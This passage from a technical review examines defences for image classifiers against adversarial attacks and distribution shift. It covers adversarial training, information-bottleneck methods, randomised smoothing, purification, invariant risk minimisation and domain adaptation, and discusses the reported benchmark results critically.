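| Oscillatory network | No | 86.81 | 70.59 | Transfer from another network | $3.99 \times 10^{18}$ |

CausalIB has the best result among the invariance methods, but it is nine points below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model and about 40 points below the leading entries. That result may fall under an attack that averages over the encoder's noise. The table leaves out results from weaker tests: Fischer and Alemi's original comparison of CEB with adversarial training, HBaR's PGD score without attacked images, and Zhu and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner results.

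The networks also differ in size and training data, so part of the gap to the leaders comes from scale. Habibi and colleagues describe a training run for the Bartoldson model that used 300 million distinct images, most of which must have been synthetic because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. CausalIB also does worse than the older adversarially trained models, which are the fairest comparison.

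A similar comparison on ImageNet isn't possible yet. Fischer and Alemi attacked their ImageNet networks only with targeted PGD, and Habibi and colleagues tested only on CIFAR images.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations at every training step, so each step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Larger networks and more images multiply the total. Habibi and colleagues calculate that training the Bartoldson model took 358 times as much computation as training their oscillatory network. They also cite Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that more computation alone is unlikely to bring current methods up to human robustness.

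Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got 95.3% from ordinary training, 84.7% from PGD training and 84.1% from TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. MART, which gives more weight to images the network already gets wrong, reached 82.2%. The leading RobustBench models lose less accuracy, and Habibi and colleagues say the largest have higher clean accuracy than their own 86.8%.

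The protection from adversarial training also depends on which image changes it uses. *InfoAT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which training against one attack gave only limited protection against others. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training on pixel changes had almost no effect on VGG16's accuracy on rotated images.

### Adding a bottleneck to adversarial training

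Discarding nuisance information might improve adversarial training even if it can't replace it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding HBaR's two penalties to three adversarial training methods, computing the penalties on clean images and the main loss on attacked ones. The results below are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Network and training | Without HBaR | With HBaR |
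|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 43.42 | 44.46 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.38 | 49.43 |
| ResNet-18, MART | 47.97 | 48.21 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 47.25 | 47.60 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 52.71 | 53.53 |
| WideResNet, MART | 45.48 | 46.99 |

Every figure rose by between 0.05 and 1.5 points. Most of the gains exceed the variation between runs, but the smallest does not. Clean accuracy rose by about a point with PGD training and hardly changed with the other two methods. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3, adding HBaR to PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 86.6% to 91.6%, by far its largest gain against that attack.

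For the ResNet-18 in the first row, a PGD attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss was, oddly, stronger than AutoAttack. It reduced accuracy to 41.17% without HBaR and 41.80% with it, so the gain against this attack is 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 against AutoAttack.

The gains probably do not come from removing information about the image. In another experiment with the WideResNet, Wang and colleagues added each term to TRADES separately. Penalizing dependence between the image and the representation, which compresses the representation, gave 45.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, over seven points below TRADES alone. Rewarding dependence on the label gave 51.50%, also below TRADES alone. Accuracy rose above that of TRADES alone only when both terms were used. The weight on compression was also 60 times smaller than in HBaR without attacked images, so there may have been very little compression.

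InfoAT takes its name and motivation from the information bottleneck but doesn't compress the representation. Its authors found that images with high mutual information between input and representation were easier to attack, and so they give those images more weight. The training loss for an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x'),y) + \lambda\, H(p(x))\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2 - \beta\, H(p(x')),$$

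where CE is the cross-entropy, $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $H$ is their entropy. The middle term penalises any difference between the outputs on the two images, and counts it more heavily if the network was unsure about the clean one.

Xu and colleagues use the entropy of the class probabilities for a single image as a stand-in for mutual information. They argue that the mutual information between an image and the network's prediction is $H(\tilde y) - H(\tilde y|x)$, and that the second term is zero for a fixed network. But the entropy they use is $H(\tilde y|x)$ itself, the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. InfoAT is therefore better described as giving more weight to uncertain images, which tend to lie near a decision boundary. This weighting could improve robustness whatever the representation contains.

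InfoAT's apparent gain over TRADES also shrinks under a stronger attack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, InfoAT raised accuracy from 53.92% to 57.95% under 20-step PGD, but only from 49.59% to 49.67% under AutoAttack. For a WideResNet, the gain was four points under PGD and half a point under AutoAttack. The extra term seems mainly to have made PGD less effective. The AutoAttack results, which Xu and colleagues present as evidence against gradient masking, do show that the network is robust, but the TRADES network is nearly as robust.

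### Learning from two teachers

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD; Kuang and colleagues, 2023) uses an adversarially trained teacher and trains the student on attacked images, with a loss term that pulls the student's internal features towards the teacher's. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher with ordinary training to recover some of the accuracy lost on clean images. In the "joint" version, the student matches the ordinary teacher's features on clean images and the adversarially trained teacher's features on attacked ones.

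On CIFAR-10, the second teacher raised clean accuracy from 83.62% to 84.02%. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 51.78% to 51.89%, too small a difference to mean much. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.25. Training took about one and a half times as long as IBD's 260 minutes. When Takahashi and colleagues adjusted the balance between the teachers during training, clean accuracy reached 86.77%, but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 47.14%, so the change mostly reflected the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

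In IBD's comparison table, TRADES and HBaR both scored 49.75% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, InfoAT scored 49.78%, and IBD scored 51.78%. RSLAD, which also learns from a robust teacher but doesn't use a bottleneck, scored 51.49%. IBD therefore beat TRADES by about two points but RSLAD by only 0.3. Most of the gain appears to come from the robust teacher, which first has to be trained on attacked images.

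IBD's compression term measures the squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's, not information, so it can remove only the nuisance information that the teacher has already discarded. The results of Engstrom and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained teacher may have discarded little.

MeanSparse, Amini and colleagues' entry on RobustBench, is a more interesting case for the invariance idea. It makes the features of an already trained network sparser, which discards some of the information they carry. The method supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

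### Searching for the worst nuisance

One can also keep the worst-case search but apply it to colour or lighting instead of individual pixels. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, do this with an image generator. They divide the generator's input into a part $z_\parallel$ that may determine the label and a part $z_\perp$ that should not, and train the classifier $f_\theta$ on

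$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where dec turns the two parts into an image. This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with a change of nuisance factor in place of a change of pixels.

The AdvMix method uses StyleGAN as its generator. StyleGAN builds an image at increasing resolutions and accepts separate inputs for each. In pictures of faces, the inputs at coarse resolutions control features such as pose, and those at fine resolutions mostly control colours.

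1. Search for the generator input that reproduces a training image, and keep its coarse part.
2. Draw a random fine part and combine it with the coarse part.
3. Adjust the fine part by gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss, without moving far from the random draw.
4. Repeat from up to five random draws, and train the classifier on the worst image found.

Gowal and colleagues also tested RandMix, which uses a random fine part instead of searching for the worst case. Comparing the two methods shows when the search is better than random variation. They trained linear classifiers on digits coloured red, green or blue, using generators trained on different shares of red digits. The figures are percentage accuracies on test digits in which all the colours were equally common.

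| Colours seen by the generator | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

RandMix samples at random, so when green and blue are rare it almost never produces them, and the classifier can do well in training while failing on both. AdvMix finds them because it searches for examples that raise the loss. Penalties on mutual information have the same weakness as RandMix because they are also averages over the data. When the colours were balanced, AdvMix did slightly worse than RandMix, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to less stable training.

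AdvMix also avoided the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. On photographs of celebrities, a "smile" detector was 90.2% accurate with ordinary training and 92.3% accurate with AdvMix, which made a fifth fewer errors. Pixel-based adversarial training gave 91.1% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 89.3% at 8/255. On three other facial attributes, AdvMix was again the most accurate, while pixel-based adversarial training always did worse than ordinary training.

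These are accuracies on ordinary test images, so they don't show whether AdvMix resists small pixel changes. The generator produces natural-looking faces and can't reproduce most adversarial patterns. The method also needs a nuisance part that doesn't affect the label. Fine colour is a safe choice for detecting smiles, but training a hair-colour detector this way would teach it to ignore hair colour.

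### Defences that come with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, needs no attacked images and gives a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and no other class exceeds $p_B$, then the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

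$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is 0.64, which covers the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is much harder to cover because it allows $\ell_2$ changes of up to 1.74. To guarantee that distance, the network would have to classify about 3,999 of every 4,000 noisy copies correctly, at a noise level that hides much of the picture. In practice, one estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

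Smoothing and penalties on mutual information both use averages, but only smoothing limits the worst case, because it averages around each image separately, including over noisy images that never occur in the data. The noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of its attacked version, so the two averages can't be very different.

Lipschitz-bounded networks provide a guarantee without noise by limiting how much any change in the image can change the class scores. The limit is usually calculated by bounding each layer and multiplying the bounds. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the combined bound is 1,024, which makes the guaranteed distance tiny. Holding every layer to a factor of one solves this, but then the network can't amplify small differences between images into a large score lead for the right class. As in the earlier example of a smooth encoder with a wide margin,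 the guarantee depends on sensitivity, and it holds whatever information the representation contains.

The bottleneck and split-representation results in the table have no guarantee of this kind, and neither do the AutoAttack scores for adversarial training.

### Purification

Purification tries to remove the adversarial pattern from an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into images in many small steps. It adds noise to the attacked image to drown out the pattern, then runs the model to remove the noise. In effect, it treats the pattern as a nuisance in the image instead of in the representation. Habibi and colleagues list DiffPure at 71.29% and a later variant by Lee and Kim at 70.47%.

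Purification doesn't use attacked images in training, but it shifts the extra computation to test time, because every prediction requires many passes through the generator. It is also hard to attack properly, because the attacker has to compute gradients through a long chain of random steps.

### The oscillatory network

Habibi and colleagues' own method has the highest reported score of the defences here that use neither adversarial training nor purification. Each feature in their network is a pair of numbers, treated as a point on a circle. In each step, the image and the neighbouring points rotate this point around the circle. After three steps, the network measures the lengths of weighted sums of the points. These lengths stay the same if all the points rotate together. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict the representation of one distorted copy of an image from another,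 which encourages it to ignore the distortions.

On CIFAR-10, the network kept 76.63% accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack, averaged over five training runs, and had 86.81% accuracy on clean images. The experiments that separate its two ingredients give direct evidence about the value of invariance.

| Network | Prediction between distorted copies | No attack | Randomised AutoAttack |
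|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| Oscillatory | No | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| Oscillatory | Yes | 86.81 | 76.63 |

Learning to ignore distortions did not make the ResNet-50 more robust. It helped the oscillatory network, but not with every training method. With BYOL, another method that predicts one distorted copy of an image from another, robust accuracy was 46.15%, well below the score without any such training. Most of the apparent robustness therefore comes from the oscillating layers.

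The figure of 76.63% is probably too high. The randomised version of AutoAttack consists of only two attacks, both based on gradients. When Habibi and colleagues tested the oscillatory network on adversarial images made against an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. The transferred images thus did more damage than attacks that used the network's own weights, which is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. The same happened with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% on transferred images and 82.11% under direct PGD.

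PGD also became more effective with more steps, lowering accuracy from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100, slightly below the AutoAttack figure. Habibi and colleagues take the steady fall as a sign that the gradients are informative. That is reasonable, but it also means that more steps might lower accuracy further. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was less effective than the gradient-based attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, which counts in the network's favour. Habibi and colleagues accept that a stronger adaptive attack could reduce accuracy further.

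The result is also fragile, like HBaR's. Replacing the pairs of numbers with groups of four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let adversarial changes escape the pull of neighbouring points, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will work. An equally simple possibility is that the attack works properly on only one of the two versions.

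A better test is possible because the only randomness is in the starting positions of the points, and the network can also run with these fixed. The full AutoAttack, including the two attacks missing from the randomised version, then applies directly. The resulting score would be comparable with the RobustBench entries, especially if the evaluation also counted as errors all images on which a transferred attack had fooled the network.

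## Do the gains last when test images come from a different distribution?

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from attacks on images from the same source as the training images. Images also change for ordinary reasons, such as fog, a new camera or an animal in an unusual place. Invariance should help more with these changes than against an attacker, because weather and background are the kind of nuisance these methods are designed to remove.

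### Three kinds of shift

A method can cope with one kind of distribution shift and fail at another, so it helps to separate three cases:

- A known nuisance takes a new value. The training digits are red or blue, and the test digits are green.
- A nuisance that the method never modelled starts to vary. A network trained on rotated digits meets thicker pen strokes.
- The link between a nuisance and the label changes. The cows stood on grass in training and now stand on sand.

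Test images with new values of a nuisance factor are the easiest case for these methods. On digits with new background colours, the method of Zhu and colleagues did best on the worst-scoring group. In *Discovery and Separation of Features*, Jaiswal and colleagues also tested pictures of chairs seen from angles that did not occur in training. Their method classified 88% correctly, against 74% for UAI and 67% to 72% for three methods that had used orientation labels. A version with only a bottleneck and no separate nuisance code reached 84%. They did not include a plain network, so the test does not show how much invariance itself helps.

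The benefit shrank as stroke thickness, a nuisance factor the method did not model, moved further from the training data. Jaiswal and colleagues tested the networks trained on rotated digits on images whose strokes were thickened in three steps. Their method made 28% fewer errors than UAI at the first step, 14% fewer at the second and only 1% fewer at the third, where its accuracy was 61.0%.

### Zero information on the training data

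Perfect invariance on the training data does not guarantee invariance on other data. Suppose half the training digits are red and half are blue, on a black background, with colour unrelated to the digit. An encoder adds the red and blue channels and ignores the green one. A red 3 and a blue 3 of the same shape then get the same code, so $I(Z;N)=0$ for ink colour $N$. The encoder also meets the stricter condition that switching any training image between red and blue leaves its code unchanged.

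Every green digit comes out of the encoder as a blank, so the classifier gives them all the same answer. With ten equally common digits, that answer is right 10% of the time. On test images with equal numbers of red, blue and green digits, the code reveals whether the ink is green, so $I(Z;N)$ rises from 0 to 0.92 bits even though the encoder is unchanged.

A different problem arises when colour and label are correlated. Suppose there are only 3s and 7s, equally common, and 90% of the red digits are 3s while 90% of the blue ones are 7s. As with the cows on grass, any code that identifies the class then also carries information about the nuisance, here at least 0.53 bits. A penalty that forced $I(Z;N)$ to zero would therefore remove information about the digit's shape as well as its colour.

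### Aligned codes and unequal label frequencies

Domain adaptation is the general form of this second problem. A network is trained on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain, then classifies the target images. A popular approach is adversarial invariance learning with the domain as the nuisance factor.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this can raise the error on the target. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates in the two domains for a problem with two classes. Let $d_Y$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies of the domains, and $d_Z$ the same distance between their codes. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If $d_Y \ge d_Z$, then

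$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_Z)^2.$$

The proof is short.

1. The classifier sees only the codes, so its predicted labels cannot differ between domains by more than the codes do. The distance between the two sets of predictions is at most $d_Z$.
2. In each domain, the distance between predicted and true label frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. Going from the true source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and on to the true target labels cannot be shorter than going directly. So $d_Y \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + d_Z + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$.
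4. For any two error rates, $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T})^2 \le 2(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T)$, which gives the bound.

If the red digits are the source and the blue ones are the target, with 3s making up 90% of one set and 10% of the other, $d_Y^2$ is 0.53. When the codes are perfectly aligned, $d_Z = 0$ and the source and target error rates must add up to at least 0.27.

The true error rate is much higher. Aligned codes force the classifier to label the same share $q$ of digits as "3" in both colors. It is then wrong on at least $0.9 - q$ of the red digits and $q - 0.1$ of the blue ones, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, or 40% on average. A classifier that used only the digit's shape could classify every digit correctly in both domains.

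Alignment can fail even when the two domains have the same label frequencies. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the two perfectly, but every point then has opposite labels in the two domains. The error rates of any classifier that uses the aligned inputs therefore add up to 1 across the two domains. The bound is zero here, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight.

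They also trained such a network to transfer from one set of digit images to another. In all four pairings they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences between the sets in how common each digit is, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The fall could equally have happened because training matched some source digits with the wrong target digits, as in the one-dimensional example.

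*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align the codes and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". One alternative is to align the codes class by class, comparing source 3s only with target 3s. But the target images have no labels, so the method must predict which ones are 3s before aligning them.

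### Invariant risk minimisation

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses a different kind of invariance. The codes can differ between domains (called environments in IRM), but the best classifier on top of the code must be the same in all of them. IRM needs training data from several environments and a record of which environment each image came from.

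Suppose the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time in every environment, while ink colour predicts it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. Ordinary training relies on colour because it is right 85% of the time overall. If colour matches the label only 10% of the time in the test images, a classifier that uses colour alone will have 10% accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should reject colour, because the best estimate of the probability that a red digit has the label usually paired with red is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, and no single classifier can give both.

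Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \arg\min_{b} R^e(\Phi,b) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder, $\beta$ the linear classifier on top, $E$ the number of training environments and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$. This is very hard to solve directly. In practice, training adds the penalty $\lambda \|\nabla_\beta R^e\|^2$ for each environment, which is zero when no small change to $\beta$ would improve the classifier there.

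Rosenfeld and colleagues then ask when IRM's solution ignores the unstable features. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Another $d_e$ features, called environmental, are normally distributed, with a mean that depends on the label differently in each environment. If the image is a linear function of all these features and the encoder is also linear, IRM recovers the ideal classifier, which uses only the stable features, when there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it relies on environmental features.

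For example, suppose two environmental features each have a variance of 1. For class $+1$, their means are $(3,1)$ in one training environment and $(1,3)$ in another, with the signs reversed for class $-1$. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but for class $+1$ their sum has a mean of 4 in both. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 99.8% of the time in each environment. The same classifier is best in both, so IRM does not rule it out. In a test environment where the means for class $+1$ are $(-3,-1)$, again with the signs reversed for class $-1$, this classifier is wrong 99.8% of the time.

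A third training environment with means of $(1,1)$ would reveal the problem, because the sum has a mean of 2 there, and no other combination of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three environments. This remedy is not feasible for photographs. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments, and they prove that a classifier using only environmental features can then have a lower training loss than the ideal one, so IRM would select it instead.

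Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the image is a non-linear function of the features, there is a bad solution that behaves almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training environments and has a nearly optimal penalised loss. On environments far enough from those, it behaves like a classifier trained the ordinary way, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental features reverse their link with the label. The failure with green ink had the same cause, since a penalty computed on training images cannot constrain the encoder on other images. The theorem does not show that training would find this bad solution. But all the results assume unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more images from the same places would not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the results to several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between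 environments.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical linear form of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss natural invariances, even in simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated IRM. It can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They attribute this to a large gap between the linear form and the full non-linear one. They also describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, which makes matters worse when data is limited.

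In response, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, a counterpart to IRM. These are average losses on two versions of coloured MNIST, where lower is better and the oracle is the target. IRM and MRI each appear twice, once with a plain penalty and once with an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the strength of the constraint during training.

| Method | Version A, training | Version A, test | Version B, training | Version B, test |
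|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRM, penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRM, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI, penalty | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

A loss of 0.69 is about the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a two-class classifier that gives both classes equal probability on every image. IRM with a penalty therefore seems to have satisfied its constraint with predictions that don't depend on the image, and its test loss beats ordinary training only because ordinary training produced confident wrong predictions. MRI came close to the oracle on both versions, so a stable solution can be learned from the coloured digits, and IRM's failure on them lies partly in its objective and in how training enforces it. Coloured digits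 are much simpler than photographs with thousands of unstable features.

### Keeping every clue

A representation may be safer if it holds several clues to the label, so that losing one does not matter. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, start from an imagined adversary who may alter the image in any way that preserves its total information about the label, and who tries to leave as little of it as possible in the code $z$. Only an encoder that reads every clue is safe from such an adversary. Nobody can compute that adversary's best move, so they add a nuisance code $z_n$ and maximise

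$$I(z;y) - \beta I(x;z) - I(z_n;y) + \alpha I(x;z,z_n).$$

The first two terms are the ordinary bottleneck. The third keeps label information out of $z_n$, and the last favors codes that together hold enough information to rebuild the image. Label information must therefore go into $z$. Jacobsen and colleagues had a similar aim with their invertible network, but an ordinary encoder and decoder are easier to scale up.

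The paper includes a lemma that $z$ keeps all the label information of an altered image if three conditions hold for that image: $z$ and $z_n$ together determine the image, $z_n$ alone carries no information about the label, and $z$ and $z_n$ are independent. The lemma is false as stated. Suppose $z$ and $z_n$ are two fair coin tosses that together make up the image, and the label is whether they match. All three conditions hold and the image determines the label, yet $z$ alone carries no information about it. The proof requires $z_n$ to be independent of $z$ and the label jointly. Jacobsen and colleagues had ruled out this case with an explicit assumption about the shift. Even the corrected conditions would have to hold on altered images, which are never used in training.

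The practical version, AENIB, adds several losses to the VIB loss. A decoder rebuilds the image, a small network learns to predict the label from $z_n$ while the encoder is trained to make it give equal probabilities for every label, and another network pushes the two codes towards independent normal distributions. For convolutional networks, the codes are computed from averages and variances at many layers, because later layers tend to lose fine detail that is available in earlier ones.

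Jeong and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its corrupted version. AugMix and PixMix distort or mix training images, and PixMix also uses an extra set of pattern-like pictures. Results are error rates in percent.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted, average | Corrupted, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.08 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| VIB | 5.98 | 15.2 | 24.9 |
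| AugMix | 6.52 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| PixMix | 5.43 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| AENIB | 4.97 | 12.3 | 19.5 |
| AENIB with PixMix | 4.67 | 8.08 | 11.4 |

AENIB clearly beat VIB. PixMix alone handled corruptions better than AENIB alone, and the two methods combined well. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary test photographs, AENIB's error was 11.6%, compared with 13.1% for PixMix and 13.4% for ordinary training.

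The gains were smaller on ImageNet. For the smaller of two transformers, clean error stayed at 25.1%, the corruption score improved from 65.9 to 65.2, and error on drawings, sculptures and other renditions fell from 70.3% to 67.1%. Accuracy on images whose original background had been replaced by one from a random class rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. That test changes the link between background and label, so the improvement suggests that the network relied a little less on the background.

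Protection was uneven on corrupted MNIST digits. Average error fell from 34.5% to 29.8%, and error on digits with motion blur fell from 46.5% to 27.1%. But error on digits with changed brightness was 89.7%, about the same as guessing, compared with 88.7% for ordinary training. Brightness is clearly a nuisance factor, but the network was trained only on clean digits, so nothing in its training pushed it to become invariant to brightness.

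To examine why AENIB helps, Jeong and colleagues removed its parts one at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One of these parts, the similarity loss, is an additional reconstruction term that compares internal features instead of pixels.

| Version | Clean error | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.71 | 26.1 |
| Full AENIB | 7.07 | 23.3 |
| Bottleneck weight ten times higher | 7.32 | 24.5 |
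| Bottleneck weight a hundred times higher | 7.38 | 26.3 |
| Without pixel reconstruction | 8.29 | 29.2 |
| Without the similarity loss | 7.95 | 28.6 |
| Without hiding the label from $z_n$ | 8.01 | 24.1 |
| Without independent codes | 7.31 | 22.4 |

Removing either reconstruction loss made the network perform worse than one with ordinary training. Hiding the label from the nuisance code added less than a point, making the codes independent hurt slightly, and more compression eliminated the gain. On this evidence, the benefit comes mostly from making the network retain the content of the image, which is nearly the opposite of discarding nuisance information. The full version also lost more than a point of clean accuracy here, unlike with the transformers.

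The nuisance code $z_n$ also helps with novelty detection, the task of flagging images that belong to none of the known classes, and a classifier that discarded nuisance information would lose this signal. Novelty detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one, so 50% is guessing. On a benchmark that also counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images as familiar, AENIB averaged 87.2%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier method. Much of that gain came from checking whether $z_n$ looked typical. For pictures of textures, adding this check raised AUROC from 75.0% to 88.9%. It did not help in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar in style. On that task, AENIB scored 86% and VIB 88%.

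Jeong and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with randomised smoothing, using noise of standard deviation 0.1. They counted the CIFAR-10 images that were classified correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm below 0.1 would change the prediction. That share rose from 39.6% with VIB to 56.8% with AENIB. Gradient masking cannot explain the gain, because the guarantee is proved and does not depend on an attack failing.

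However, the guaranteed distance of 0.1 is only a fifth of the usual $\ell_2$ limit on CIFAR-10. It requires the network to classify about 84% of an image's noisy copies correctly, whereas a distance of 0.5 at the same noise level would require it to misclassify fewer than one copy in three million. The test is therefore close to a test of resistance to Gaussian noise, where AENIB was already strong. Jeong and colleagues report no PGD or AutoAttack results, so AENIB's robustness to attack cannot be compared directly with that of CausalIB or the adversarially trained models.

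### Does resistance to attack come with resistance to shift?

AENIB improved robustness to both attack and distribution shift, but a method can improve one without the other. CEB's gains on corrupted photographs looked sounder than its gains under attack. Adversarial training can instead improve robustness to attack but not to distribution shift. Suppose, for example, that the shape of a digit gives a feature of $\pm 0.1$ that always matches the label, and the shade of the paper gives a feature of $\pm 1$ that matches it 90% of the time. The attacker may change each feature by 0.2.

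An ordinarily trained classifier can rely on shape and label every image correctly, but the attacker can reverse that feature on every image. A classifier that uses only shade keeps its 90% accuracy under attack, so adversarial training produces that classifier. If the link between shade and label later reverses, so that they match 10% of the time, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy drops to 10%, while the ordinary one still labels every unattacked image correctly.

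Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) study this conflict in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. For linear regression on normally distributed features, they show that adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit makes a model rely more on spurious features (those whose link with the label may not last). With an $\ell_\infty$ limit, this happens only when the spurious features have a larger scale than the reliable ones, as in the example. They also find that adversarially trained image classifiers rely on backgrounds more than ordinary ones do. Removing the background from the representation would counter this tendency, so invariance might be useful alongside adversarial training.

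A distribution shift can also weaken protection against attack. *OODRobustBench* (2023) attacked 706 robust models on shifted images and found that their accuracy under attack fell severely. Robustness on shifted images tended to rise roughly linearly with robustness on familiar ones. Gains from better adversarial training therefore partly carry over, but the paper predicts from this relation that existing methods are unlikely to reach high accuracy under attack on shifted images.

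Both the kind of shift and its strength affect which network looks best. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested more than 40 ImageNet classifiers on 14 changes of weather and style, each at five strengths. They made the images with a diffusion model. For every class and every shift, they trained a small set of extra weights $\theta_{\text{shift}}$ and added them to the model's own weights $\theta$ in adjustable amounts:

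$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}.$$

Raising $s$ changes a scene from light snow to heavy snow. The early steps of generation fix the layout of the picture, and the extra weights are off during those steps, so the object keeps roughly the same shape and position.

A classifier's failure point is the smallest shift strength $s$ at which it gets an image wrong. This resembles the smallest successful change in Carlini and Wagner's attack, but is measured without searching for the worst direction. Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on both the type and strength of the shift, so testing at only one strength can make a less robust network look better. Pre-training without labels gave more robustness than pre-training with labels on a larger dataset. Vision state-space models, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were more robust than transformers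 and convolutional networks.

A strong shift can turn the object in a generated picture into something else, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Dünkel and colleagues therefore run four similarity checks and discard any picture that fails two. On hand-labelled examples, this caught 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right class and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. The generator itself also lowers accuracy, since a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 74% of the unshifted pictures. The drop in accuracy as $s$ rises is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself.

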